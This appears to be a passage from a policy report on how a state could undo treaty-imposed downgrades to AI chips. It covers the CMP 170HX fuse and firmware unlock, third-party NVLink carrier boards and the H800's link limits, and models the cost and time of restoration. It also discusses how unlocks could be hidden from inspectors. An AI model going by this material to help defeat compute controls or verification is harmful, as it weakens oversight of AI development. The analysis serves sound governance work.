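The FP32 figure is 65 per cent of the A100's, which matches the card's share of active multiprocessors (70 out of 108). The unlock therefore removed the throttling completely, and only the disabled multiprocessors still limited the card's speed. By the same proportion, 70 multiprocessors should reach about 202 TFLOPS in FP16 and BF16. The cards reached 81 and 85 per cent of that, but GPUs rarely reach their rated speed.

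INT8 calculations still ran at about 7 per cent of the A100's speed, but the testers easily worked around this limit. They stored models with four bits per parameter and calculated in 16 bits, which avoided the slow INT8 circuits.

The slow PCIe connection was more of a nuisance. The testers could split a large model across several cards in two ways. In the first, each card holds some of the model's layers and passes a small intermediate result to the next card. In the second, all the cards work on every layer together and constantly exchange data. With a 72-billion-parameter model on two cards, the first method processed a 4,000-token prompt at 1,084 tokens per second and the second at 420.

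With the first method, the eight cards ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, at 30 tokens per second. They logged no serious faults during the session, and the hottest card reached 60 °C. A single card ran the 72-billion-parameter model, which it could not have loaded before the unlock, at 27 tokens per second.

Training would be much harder over the same connection. Sending the 140 GB of gradients in the earlier example would take almost three minutes at 0.85 GB per second. The cards ended up with a handicap similar to the one Scher and Thiergart want to impose. A treaty couldn't rely on this card's handicap, though, because soldering the capacitors back on removes part of it and the November attack removes most of the rest.

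Some published figures for the card are wrong. King of Computer Media gives its unlocked FP32 speed as 94 TFLOPS, nearly five times the speed of a real A100. In the same sentence, it describes this as a 31-fold increase over 0.39 TFLOPS, but that increase would give about 12 TFLOPS, which is in line with the July test. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* gives the memory bandwidth as 700 to 800 gigabytes per second, about half the measured value. In the forum thread, a reader estimated that an unlocked card would run a 70-billion-parameter model at 2.5 to 4 tokens per second, and another user pointed to the measured 27.

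### The cards restored to 80 GB

Kate examined ten of the 8 GB cards. Nine had 80 GB of working memory and one had 64 GB. According to Ernicke, she checked them with extensive reads and writes and by running real AI software. The 8 GB version has five memory stacks of 16 GB each, so the software unlock presumably used four, and the physical attack added the fifth.

It also turned on more of the die. Her cards had 120 to 126 working multiprocessors, compared with 108 in a retail A100. In one FP16 multiply-add test that does not use the tensor cores, a card with 124 multiprocessors reached 85.9 TFLOPS and a retail A100 reached 72.5. Popular AI gives 50.1 for a card with only the software unlock.

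The restored card was 18 per cent faster than the A100 in that test, although it had only 15 per cent more multiprocessors. Differences in clock speed or power may account for the rest. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautions that the claim of beating an A100 rests on this single benchmark. A safer claim is that the restored cards are in the same class as an A100, which is still a large improvement for a card that Nvidia sold with a fiftieth of the A100's FP32 speed.

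Two of Kate's cards also communicated over NVLink, using all 12 of an A100's connections. If these run at the A100's normal speed of about 300 gigabytes per second in each direction, they could send the 140 GB of gradients in roughly half a second. Kate also measured up to 13 gigabytes per second over PCIe. Four lanes can carry only about 8 gigabytes per second even at fourth-generation speed, so somebody must have added capacitors to the board. NVLink would also have needed added parts, since Nvidia left its components off. A complete restoration therefore takes both an attack on the chip and ordinary rework, which is the easier of the two.

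In *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, Leong (2026) puts the cost of the equipment at $8 to $10. The labour costs more. Ernicke reports that each card needs some soldering and then one to 48 hours of repeated attempts. The changes to the fuses are permanent, and a mistake can destroy the card. Popular AI mentions both failures and successes by other owners at this stage, but nobody has published a failure rate.

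All ten of Kate's cards had more working multiprocessors than an A100 needs, and nine had all their memory, although Tom's Hardware says that Nvidia made the CMP 170HX from dies that were defective or not good enough for the A100. For most of the cards, the limits on memory and multiprocessors therefore look like a commercial decision. But Ernicke doesn't think the tests can settle whether Nvidia was hiding defects or only differentiating its products. A die can also fail for reasons that these tests would miss, such as drawing too much power at normal speed.

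Ten cards is a small sample, and people who get poor results may be less likely to publish them. Digital Citizen warns that 32 or 40 GB may be more realistic for many boards, but gives no test results. All eight cards in the July test and all ten of Kate's had at least 64 GB.

The restored cards would also change category under the US export rules. A GA100 with 124 multiprocessors has a theoretical FP16 speed of about 358 TFLOPS, which gives it a TPP score of about 5,700, well over the 4,800 that triggered the 2023 restrictions. The card Nvidia sold was far below that threshold. A treaty that scored chips by their performance at the time of sale would therefore undercount the restored cards. Counting them correctly would require knowing what is on the die and in the package.

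### What buyers pay for an unlockable card

The price of a used CMP 170HX roughly indicates how much people wanted its limits removed. In October 2021, the card was on sale for slightly more than its launch price (Tyson, 2021, *Nvidia CMP 170HX cryptomining flagship listed at US$4,500*). Two years later, after Ethereum mining had ended, cards from closed mining farms sold for $400 to $500 in China. By early 2026 they cost $100 to $200.

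Prices rose after the unlock became public. One forum user remembers the price going from $200 to $600 on the day of the announcement. Others had ordered cards on Alibaba at $500 to $600, and the sellers told them to pay double or cancel. MPAK (2026), in *Старенькие майнинговые карты Nvidia CMP 170HX взлетели в цене на порядок*, reported on 8 August that prices had risen about tenfold. King of Computer Media gave prices of $415 to $555 in China and around $1,500 on eBay that month, so sellers outside China were charging nearly three times as much.

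By 12 November the card cost $2,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*, which priced an 80 GB A100 at $20,000. The card's price had risen about 17-fold from $150. The general memory shortage must have contributed, but the jump on the day of the announcement came from the unlock.

The remaining gap of $17,500 roughly measures what buyers think they give up by not getting a real A100. They risk destroying the card, get no warranty and have to do a lot of work themselves. A government that could not buy A100s at any price would care less about most of these drawbacks. It could also have collected cards for $150 each before anyone else knew what was in them.

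### How a treaty downgrade would differ

The A100's die dates from 2020, and Nvidia has since designed several generations of chips that may resist both attacks. King of Computer Media notes, however, that the H100 and Blackwell chips also rely on this kind of protected firmware to keep one customer's data hidden from another. Nobody has shown that Pry's flaw exists in them. But a treaty covering existing chips would be subject to whatever flaws they have, and a government could search for those flaws in secret indefinitely.

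Nvidia needed the limits to keep AI customers buying A100s in 2021 and 2022, and they did that. The company had little reason to defend them afterwards, and it never had to design them to withstand a national intelligence service. A lock meant to enforce a treaty would face more powerful attackers, but it would presumably also be better engineered and regularly tested by outsiders. A university researcher and some hobbyists defeated Nvidia's limits, so their success is weak evidence of what a well-funded state could do.

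Kate points out that some of Nvidia's fuses grant more access when they blow, so an attacker can loosen restrictions by blowing more of them. She argues that in a secure design, blowing a fuse should only ever make a chip more restricted. A treaty body could ask for this design in future chips but could not add it to those already in data centres.

Nvidia also left the disabled memory in the package. If the mining card had contained only 8 GB, no change to its software or fuses could have given it 80 GB. A treaty could require new chips to contain only the memory they are allowed to use. Removing memory from existing accelerators would mean opening the package, so inspectors would probably have to disable it, as Nvidia did. They would probably have to disable multiprocessors too, because nobody can remove them from a finished die.

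The owners of mining cards also worked in private and had no deadline. A treaty could put the chips it covers under cameras and have inspectors test the speed and memory of random samples. Soldering parts to thousands of boards would be hard to hide from the inspectors. A software unlock would be much easier to hide, especially if the owner can reverse it before a test, as CMP 170HX owners can.

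## Links between chips: third-party carrier boards and the A800 and H800 limits

Restoring a single accelerator is of limited use for training, because developers split the work across hundreds or thousands of chips. Groups of these chips pool gradients after each step, and the chips must also exchange other data.

The heaviest traffic comes from tensor parallelism, which divides every layer of a model among several chips. The chips have to combine their partial results four times per layer for each token of training text. For a typical 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, split over eight chips, each chip sends about 9 MB per token:

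80 layers × 4 exchanges × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes × 1.75 ≈ 9.2 MB

The factor of 1.75 comes from the usual method of adding up results across eight chips, in which each chip sends seven-eighths of the data twice. At 400 trillion operations per second, the calculations for one token take each chip about 130 microseconds. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second over NVLink (Nvidia's figure of 900 counts both directions), so exchanging results adds about 20 microseconds. Over a 50-gigabyte-per-second network, the exchange would add 184 microseconds, so the chips would spend more time communicating than calculating. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server.

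### Carrier boards for used V100s

The V100 is a data-centre GPU that Nvidia launched in 2017. One version is a flat module called SXM2, which plugs into a carrier board. Nvidia rates its NVLink at 300 gigabytes per second, compared with 32 for PCI Express, counting both directions. Used modules are now cheap, but they don't fit an ordinary computer. In *S.X.M/specifications*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, someone designing a board for the V100 could find no detailed public documentation of the socket or the links. One reply said that only server manufacturers could get this type of hardware, but another user suggested that this hadn't stopped people in China.

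The simplest third-party boards hold one module and connect it to PCI Express. Nasir's *$200 Nvidia server AI GPU hacked into a PCIe card* describes a V100 running on one. Zuhair's *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA's Top H100 AI GPUs* reports a Chinese adapter for the H100. Such a board can make a module usable without its server, but it has no second GPU to connect to over NVLink.

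Boards for two modules do have working NVLink. The best measurements are in alelec's *datacentre under the desk* (2026), a blog post by someone who sells a dual-V100 card for AU$1,550. The post identifies the carrier as a GAI NV-V3 but doesn't name its manufacturer or country. The board connects two of each module's six links, for a theoretical 51 gigabytes per second in one direction. A direct copy between the GPUs reached 33 gigabytes per second, about four times what the card's eight PCI Express lanes could carry but less than a quarter of the 150 that all six links would provide.

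With the faster link, the pair processed only 7 to 9 per cent more text than with the standard Windows software when running 16 to 32 requests at once. An earlier test had suggested a gain of 40 to 50 per cent, but only because one GPU was overheating. The blogger had a reason to exaggerate but corrected the figure downwards, which makes the result more believable. The tests covered only inference, and training would depend more on the link.

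For boards with four modules, the evidence is mostly from sellers. *The V100 SXM2 Homelab Bible*, an anonymous and unverified online guide, puts the price of one from the Chinese company 1CATai at $400 to $425, and of two-module boards from its affiliate 39com at $230 to $380. Alibaba's *V100 SXM2 4-Card GPU Baseboard* is a listing for a similar product at about £400. Both mention 300 gigabytes per second, and the guide says this is the speed between each pair of GPUs. That can't be right if every module connects directly to the other three. Each link carries 50 gigabytes per second, so the six links would be split as follows:

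6 links ÷ 3 neighbours = 2 links per pair

2 links × 50 GB/s = 100 GB/s per pair

The guide also credits 1CATai with reverse-engineering the NVLink protocol. The company may not have needed to do this, because the circuits that run the protocol are inside the GPU dies. ServeTheHome's *Inspur NF5488M5 GPU Baseboard Assembly* notes that SXM2 systems generally connect their GPUs directly, so the board between them is mostly wiring. The hard part was probably finding out which signal each contact carries. PulseAugur's *Chinese hackers reverse-engineer NVIDIA Tesla V100 GPU, offer cheaper replica* summarises a Reddit post about a group that spent a year working this out for 2,963 contacts. Despite the headline, the post seems to describe a real V100 package on a new, smaller board. The 16 GB version costs 1,499 yuan (about $220) and supposedly has full NVLink, but the post gives no benchmark.

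If inspectors removed the link hardware from V100 carrier boards, the owners could therefore buy replacement boards for roughly $100 per GPU and plug the modules in without soldering. The replacements would provide slower links, in groups of two or four GPUs. The guide calls 1CATai's planned eight-module board "vaporware". There seems to be no public teardown or benchmark of a comparable third-party board for the A100's SXM4 modules. However, a designer would have Nvidia's own four-GPU A100 board to copy, which Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A100 PCIe 4.0 GPU* lists.

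### Switch chips and rack-scale systems

Wiring eight GPUs directly to one another is awkward because a V100 has only six links, too few to reach seven neighbours. Nvidia's solution is the NVSwitch, a separate chip that passes data between any two GPUs. Nvidia's manual for its Fabric Manager software (2019, last updated September 2026) describes the H100 server board as having eight GPUs and four switches. Each GPU has 18 links, four to each of two switches and five to each of the other two.

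A workshop can't make an NVSwitch. According to Nvidia, the H100-generation NVSwitch has 2,645 solder balls and 128 high-speed lanes, and a copy would also have to handle Nvidia's proprietary protocol. A state could salvage switches from dead server boards, since moving them is much like moving a GPU package. But if inspectors had removed the switches connecting 100,000 H100s, the owner would need 50,000 replacements, and dead boards would probably supply only a fraction of that number.

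The owner might also try connecting the GPUs directly, without switches. An H100 has 18 links, so each of the eight GPUs could have two links to each of the other seven. This would use 14 links and keep 78 per cent of the bandwidth when all eight GPUs exchange data equally. It is unclear whether Nvidia's firmware and drivers would accept this layout.

Any new H100 board would also have to carry much faster signals than a V100 board. Each V100 lane runs at 25 gigabits per second, close to the 28 on the RTX 5090's memory lines, which the conversion factories already handle. The A100's lanes run at 50 and the H100's at 100. Faster signals fade more quickly in copper and leave less room for error in the wiring. But Nvidia describes the switch's electrical interfaces as compatible with 400-gigabit Ethernet and InfiniBand, a fast network for linking servers, so companies that make such network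 equipment, including some in China, have relevant experience.

Rack-scale systems are much harder to rebuild. Advanced HPC's *NVLink & NVLink Switch* describes Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, in which 72 GPUs can all communicate with one another, each at 1,800 gigabytes per second. The switches sit in their own trays, and cables at the back of the rack join them to the GPUs. Each GPU has 18 links, and each link needs two pairs of wires in each direction:

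72 GPUs × 18 links × 4 pairs = 5,184 pairs of wires

Each pair carries 200 gigabits per second, eight times the speed of a V100 lane, through connectors that must line up whenever a technician slides a tray into place. A state would need the switch chips, cables, connectors and a rack built to fine tolerances to replace this system. That makes the system an attractive target for a treaty limit, and inspectors could remove the switch trays and cables without touching the GPUs, which would still work over the ordinary network.

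Chinese engineers can build systems of this size. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 of the company's Ascend accelerators, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) covers how to run large models on it. But the system uses Huawei's own links, which Nvidia's GPUs can't connect to through NVLink. A state that lost its Nvidia switches might do better to buy more Ascend systems than to copy Nvidia's.

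The ordinary network is the easiest part to restore, because a technician can plug in a new network card within minutes. A treaty limit on that network would therefore need the cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose.

### How Nvidia limited the A800 and H800

The A800 and H800 are versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia made for China after the export rules of October 2022. Those rules covered chips that combined high computing performance with a total data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the links between chips. According to Lenovo Press, the A800 differs from the A100 only in its NVLink speed, which is 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800's NVLink speed is also 400, down from 900 on the H100. The wider rules of 2023 dropped the data transfer threshold.

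Nvidia made the cut by reducing the number of links. Its Fabric Manager manual gives the H800 eight, on the same generation of switch that connects to all 18 of an H100's:

H100: 18 links × 50 GB/s = 900 GB/s

H800: 8 links × 50 GB/s = 400 GB/s

The A800 appears to follow the same pattern. A pair of A100 PCI Express cards needs three NVLink bridges, according to Lenovo Press, while Nvidia rates one A800 model at 400 gigabytes per second with two bridges.

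Nvidia's manual doesn't explain what disables the H800's other ten links. If the carrier board lacked the wires for them, an owner could restore them by plugging the module into an H100 board. Missing wires are unlikely to be the cause, since the US rule rated the chip and not the server around it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia also reduced the H800's performance in 64-bit arithmetic, which a carrier board can't do. The limit on links is therefore probably in the fuses, the firmware or both. Kate got all 12 links working on the CMP 170HX, which has the same die as the A800, so a limit of this kind isn't necessarily permanent. Her result is weaker evidence about the H800, which has a newer die.

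The manual also describes a much weaker way to disable links, in which cloud operators turn off a GPU's NVLinks in software when they assign a customer only that GPU. The server's owner controls that setting, so it would be useless as a treaty limit without inspectors.

### How DeepSeek worked around the limit

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In the earlier example of tensor parallelism, the H800's slower links would raise the communication time from 20 to 46 microseconds per token. If the chips couldn't calculate while they communicated, each token would take about 17 per cent longer than on H100s. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek report that NVLink achieved about 160 of its theoretical 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, so the slowdown would be somewhat larger.

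DeepSeek avoided most of this slowdown by training without tensor parallelism. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it could do this because it used memory carefully. The engineers divided the model's layers into 16 stages on different GPUs and scheduled the work so that communication overlapped with calculation.

DeepSeek also designed the model to suit the network. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks called experts. A layer has 256 experts spread over eight servers, and each token goes to eight experts. In the worst case, a token would cross the network eight times. DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, so it crosses the network at most four times, and NVLink passes it between GPUs inside each server. Sending tokens to the experts in an 8-bit format instead of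 a 16-bit one halved that part of the traffic.

The workarounds took engineering effort and some computing power. During training, up to 20 of each H800's 132 multiprocessors, about 15 per cent, handled communication. Some of that loss would have occurred on H100s too, because much of the work was moving data to and from the InfiniBand network. The H800's link limit didn't prevent the training of DeepSeek-V3, which was competitive with leading models of its time.

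Slow links can also limit inference speed when a model is too large for one server. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that DeepSeek uses groups of 144 H800s to generate text. Zhao and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3's theoretical maximum speed is about 67 tokens per second for each user on a network of 50 gigabytes per second per GPU, and about 1,200 with the links of an NVL72. A treaty that slowed the links inside groups of chips would also hinder some permitted uses, which is a reason to leave those links fast, as Scher and Thiergart propose.

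### Whether anyone has lifted the limit

No widely known public report describes anyone restoring the missing links on an A800 or H800, but this is only weak evidence that it can't be done.

Most of these chips belong to companies, which have little reason to publish a successful unlock. An announcement could attract US regulators' attention and help competitors, and Nvidia could use the details to close the flaw in later chips. The people who unlocked the CMP 170HX wanted others to know, and they could test most of the cheap card's functions in one computer. Testing an H800's links requires at least two modules and a suitable carrier board, and puts expensive, working hardware at risk.

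The possible gain was also modest. Once DeepSeek had shown how to train well on H800s, other companies could copy its methods without modifying their hardware. Buyers who needed faster links had other options, such as smuggled H100s. Even the weaker H20 has the same link layout as the H100, according to the Fabric Manager manual.

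## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Only one of the cases so far, the CMP 170HX, clearly ended with owners removing a limit that a manufacturer had imposed on purpose.

| Case | Layer changed | Deliberate limit lifted? | Scarce input | Scale shown | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server-board conversion | Board | No | Donor cards | One factory dismantled over 4,000 cards in a month | Good for the method, moderate for the count |
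| 48 GB memory doubling | Board and firmware | No, it added memory the card never had | Suitable firmware at first, then donor GPUs and memory chips | Cards on general sale, but no count | Strong: independent tests and a filmed conversion |
| Accelerator repair | Board | No | Diagnostic skill and test servers | Two firms can repair up to 700 chips a month | Moderate: the firms' own figures, with no success rates |
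| CMP 170HX | Firmware, fuses and board | Yes | Knowledge of a flaw | A free tool for the software unlock; ten cards in the fuller restoration | Strong for the results, weak for failure rates |
| Carrier boards | Board | No | Details of the socket; switch chips for larger systems | V100 boards on sale for one to four modules | Good for two modules, weak for four |
| A800 and H800 | None known | No public case | Probably a flaw in the firmware or fuse protection | None | Weak: only an absence of reports |

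### Repair, enlargement and restoration

Press reports often fail to distinguish between three kinds of work. Repair makes a broken chip work as it did before. Enlargement gives a card something its maker never included, such as another 24 GB of memory. Restoration brings back a capability that somebody deliberately removed, so it is the only one of the three that reverses a downgrade.

Gamers Nexus covers repair and enlargement in a single sentence about the shops it visited. The smugglers who get RTX 5090s into China have already bypassed export restrictions, though TechRadar describes the factories that rebuild the cards as doing so. Mujtaba, in *Chinese Factories Dismantling Thousands of NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 "Gaming" GPUs*, writes that factories turn RTX 4090s into "AI" solutions, although the cards could already run AI models. For judging a treaty, these conversions belong with repair,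 because each GPU ends up with the capabilities it started with.

The 48 GB RTX 4090 is harder to classify. The workshops did get past a restriction, because the card's standard firmware can't handle 48 GB even though its die can. But Nvidia had sold the card with 24 GB and hadn't taken any memory away, and nobody outside the company knows how hard it tried to stop people from adding more. In the CMP 170HX, by contrast, the extra memory was already in the package and Nvidia had switched it off.

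Repair and memory enlargement still show that workshops have most of the skills a state would need to reverse a board-level downgrade. Repairers can find and replace a failed part, and the workshops that enlarge a card's memory can also obtain a new board and match firmware to it. These skills matter much less for a limit inside the die. For example, soldering skill would probably not help a government restore the H800's missing links.

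Neither the 4,000 cards that one factory dismantled in a month nor the 700 accelerators that two firms can repair count as restored chips. The two main sets of measurements from restored CMP 170HX cards cover eighteen cards in total. Other owners have used the free unlocking tool, but nobody has counted them.

### What happened at each layer

Workshops repeated board changes in volume and on several generations of hardware, partly because a design for one product can carry over to the next. Tom's Hardware reports, in an article about a counterfeit RTX 4090, that the RTX 4090's AD102 GPU has the same arrangement of contacts as the previous generation's GA102. The RTX 3090 uses the GA102, so its two-sided board would have been an easy starting point for the 48 GB card. The counterfeit had a relabelled GPU from an RTX 3080 Ti, so inspectors should not rely on the markings on a package.

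Board work can also fail. Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 4090 gets cooked beyond salvation* describes a repair shop's attempt to revive one of the 48 GB cards. The repairer replaced memory and patched several signal paths, but couldn't save the card because the copper inside the board was too badly damaged. A factory that fits new boards avoids this problem, as long as the GPU package still works.

Changing only one layer may achieve nothing. In a video that Tom's Hardware describes, a repairer named Gomes and his team loaded the 48 GB firmware onto a standard RTX 4090. The card then reported 48 GB, but the team expected it to crash if a program tried to use more than the 24 GB installed.

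Firmware limits worked until a leak or a flaw let people bypass them on many cards at once. Leaked material helped people bypass the RTX 4090's memory limit, and a flaw let them bypass the main limits on the CMP 170HX, a mining card. The CMP 170HX's price jumped as soon as the unlock became public, even for unmodified cards, because buyers could now unlock them themselves.

Before the unlock, owners could only work around the throttled multiply-add. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) reports that this workaround raised FP32 performance in AI software more than 15-fold, about half the gain from the full unlock. But somebody had to adapt each program to use it, whereas the unlock worked for all of them.

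The limits that depended most directly on fuses lasted longest. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Crypto Mining Processor 170HX Card Spotted with 164 MH/s Hash Rate* (September 2021) noted that Nvidia had limited the card's PCIe connection on purpose. Kate's physical attack defeated most of the remaining limits just over five years later, although few people had been trying for much of that time. Fuses may also help limit the A800 and H800, which nobody has publicly restored.

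No public case shows anyone refitting HBM to finished accelerators in volume. The alleged smuggling scheme removed memory from packages, but the buyers could throw the rest away. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100's security, excludes attacks that open the package because they have a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon. The study considers an attacker who wants to read data and might not mind if the chip died afterwards, whereas someone replacing the memory would need the chip to keep working for years.

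### Fixed costs and costs per card

The cost of restoring a stock of chips has a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of chips:

total cost = F + cN

F is the one-off cost of finding a method and setting up the work, c is the cost of applying the method to each card, and N is the number of cards. Board work usually has a modest F, mainly for designing a board and equipping a workshop, but c stays about the same no matter how many cards the workshop has finished. Breaking a firmware limit may need a very large F. Once somebody has done it, though, c is little more than the cost of running a program.

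Suppose that board work costs $1 million to set up and $500 per card, a little above the $430 that VIK-on's kit and memory cost. Suppose also that a firmware break costs $20 million, enough to pay 100 researchers $200,000 each for a year, and then $5 per card. These figures are only illustrative:

| Number of cards | Board work | Firmware break |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.5 million | $20 million |
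| 100,000 | $51 million | $20.5 million |
| 1,000,000 | $501 million | $25 million |

The firmware break becomes cheaper at about 38,400 cards:

($20 million − $1 million) ÷ ($500 − $5) ≈ 38,400

A workshop with a few hundred cards would never pay for this research, but a government with hundreds of thousands of accelerators easily could. F may also be much lower than $20 million. A university researcher and a group of hobbyists broke the CMP 170HX's limits, and AI is making the follow-up work cheaper. According to a user in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, one person who doesn't code got a DeepSeek model running on four unlocked cards by having Claude, Anthropic's AI model, work on it for a few days.

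c should include the cost of accelerators that the work ruins. If board work destroys one accelerator in twenty and each is worth $20,000, the losses add $1,000 per accelerator, twice the assumed cost of the work. Restoring 100,000 accelerators would then cost $151 million instead of $51 million. The state might also be unable to replace the 5,000 it lost. A software change is much less likely to destroy accelerators.

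But a firmware break is less predictable. The researchers may spend the whole $20 million and find nothing, while a factory that fits missing parts knows roughly what it will get. N is also smaller than it looks if the stock is mixed, because one flaw may affect only one generation of chips. A state with three generations might have to pay F three times. Even cards of one model can differ. One user in the same forum thread warned that software can't unlock CMP 170HX cards from certain production batches, but the same post got the card's speed badly wrong, and another user hadn't heard of anyone failing to unlock a card.

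The fuller restoration of the CMP 170HX has features of both methods. Other owners could reuse Kate's research, but they still had to work on each card separately and risk destroying it. A treaty body would want limits like the 170HX's, where c stays high even after someone has worked out how to undo them.

One way to raise c is to make each chip's lock different. Gu and colleagues explain that every H100 has its own identity key, which Nvidia burns into fuses during manufacture. A regulator could tie each operating licence to one chip's key, so a copy would not work on any other chip. But the owner could still exploit a flaw in the licence-checking code across the whole stock.

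### Whether newer chips should resist better

With the H100's generation, Nvidia introduced confidential computing, a security system meant to protect a customer's data from the company that runs the server. Nvidia therefore had to consider attackers who can handle the hardware and try to replace its firmware. A government restoring its own chips would have the same access.

Gu and colleagues pieced together how an H100 starts. A small security processor inside the GPU checks its own firmware before running it, and on some boards a separate chip checks that firmware as well. The security processor then checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of code for the next processor, and that code checks the rest before running it.

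An H100 can also prove which firmware it is running, a process called attestation. It produces a signed report containing 64 records, each with a digital fingerprint of a piece of firmware or a setting. A computer then compares the fingerprints with Nvidia's approved values. Inspectors could use these reports to find chips whose owners had changed the firmware.

Chips can also have rollback protection, which makes them refuse firmware older than a version number held in secure memory (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). This would help against leaks of old signed firmware and against flaws the maker had already fixed, but only on chips that had received the update. Inspectors would therefore need to confirm the version on every chip at the start of a treaty.

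Together, these protections give good reason to expect an H100 to resist hobbyists better than the CMP 170HX did, but weaker reason to expect it to resist a state. The mining card also checked signatures, and its protection failed because of a flaw in the security firmware itself. Petrie and Aarne caution that signed firmware is harder to get around than ordinary software but not fully resistant to physical attacks.

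Outsiders also can't examine much of the H100's system, so Gu and colleagues had to infer parts of it from patents, drivers and the traffic between components. They found several information leaks in that traffic and reported them to Nvidia. Their experiments mainly tested whether a customer's data stays private, so they don't show how long the signature checks would hold out against a determined owner.

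*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms that a regulator or treaty body might use. Ansari concludes that the gap between today's commercial protections and ones that could resist a state with physical access "remains substantial", although it is narrowing. The paper's ratings of the mechanisms are based on published literature, not on attempts to break the chips. But the history of similar protections in ordinary processors supports some caution, because researchers have repeatedly found flaws in SGX, Intel's system for protecting sensitive programs.

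Ansari is even less optimistic about limits on the links between chips. According to the review, limits built into the chip are speculative, but limits on the surrounding network could be ready fairly soon. The H800 is only a partial precedent for built-in limits because Nvidia slowed all of the chip's NVLink connections, whereas the proposals would leave the links inside a pod fast.

According to Ansari, treaty hardware should leave evidence of tampering that inspectors can find, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs of diverted material, but it doesn't have to be impossible to tamper with. Petrie and Aarne agree that such evidence is enough to verify what a state has done while it still wants to appear compliant. A state that openly leaves the agreement won't care about evidence, so promises about future use require hardware that disables the chip before the owner can remove the limit.

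*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware much like the retrofit that Scher and Thiergart describe. The hardware would have to withstand attacks by states, and several technical problems remain. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker may find retrofitted parts easier to separate from the chip than built-in ones. They estimate that chips with built-in protection would displace older ones in the most advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work.

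## How long a state would need, and what would slow it down

A government that broke a treaty would want back tens of thousands of chips, and perhaps a million. If workers have to undo the downgrade board by board, a simple formula gives the time they would need:

T = L + N ÷ (k × r × y)

T is the total time in months, and L is the preparation time, when the state designs any new boards, equips factories and trains workers. The state wants N working chips back and has k factories, each handling r chips a month. The yield, y, is the share of chips that work after rework.

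### Restoring 100,000 or 1,000,000 chips

Suppose that preparation takes 2 months, each factory handles 4,000 chips a month, and 95 per cent of the chips work afterwards. Ten factories would then turn out 38,000 working chips a month:

10 × 4,000 × 0.95 = 38,000

2 + 100,000 ÷ 38,000 ≈ 4.6 months

2 + 1,000,000 ÷ 38,000 ≈ 28 months

Fifty factories would restore the million chips in about 7 months.

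The preparation time and the yield are assumptions. The monthly output is a figure one Chinese factory manager reported for December 2023, when his workers were dismantling gaming cards. Accelerators would probably take longer, because they cost more to ruin and need whole servers for testing. The last column of the table shows the result if each accelerator takes four times as long.

| Factories | Chips to restore | Months at 4,000 per factory | Months at 1,000 per factory |
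|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 4.6 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 28 | 107 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 7.3 | 23 |

Even 1,000 a month is twice what the larger Shenzhen repair firm says it can manage. At that firm's rate of 500 a month, ten factories would need about 23 months for 100,000 chips. But putting back known parts should be quicker than ordinary repair.

Two months may also be too short for preparation. The smaller Shenzhen firm took about half a year to reach 200 repairs a month. If preparation (L) took 6 months, every figure in the table would rise by four months. Extra factories wouldn't offset this delay, because they shorten only the production time.

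A lower yield would ruin many more chips but add little time. If it fell to 80 per cent, ten factories would need 5.1 months for 100,000 chips instead of 4.6, and would ruin 25,000 instead of about 5,300.

The formula suits work that somebody has to repeat on every board, but not removing a firmware limit, where research takes nearly all the time.

### The first 10,000 chips

A state can start using restored chips long before it has them all. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty from MIRI that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to do that much computing. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 H100s with fast links would need little more than a day:

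2 years × 16 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1.2 days

Once prepared, ten factories could restore 10,000 chips in about eight days, or in a month at the slower rate.

Scher and colleagues set that line slightly below the computing used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, so crossing it would not in itself give a state anything new. A training run a hundred times larger would take the same 10,000 chips about four months. Other governments would therefore have time to respond during training as well as restoration, but they couldn't count on having until the last chip was restored.

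A treaty's notice period should also be longer than the restoration time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as perhaps the closest precedent. START allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice. If a similar AI treaty let a state begin restoring chips on the day it gave notice, ten factories at the faster rate could finish 100,000 before the six months ended. The limits would have to stay in force, and the inspectors in place, until the notice expired. A state might give no notice, as when Russia suspended its participation in a later arms treaty with the United States, alleging American violations.

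### Secret preparation

Much of the preparation would be hard for outsiders to see. Engineers could design boards on a computer and practise on gaming cards that the treaty didn't cover. If a state finished this work before it broke the treaty, restoring 100,000 chips would take 2.6 months from the day production began instead of 4.6.

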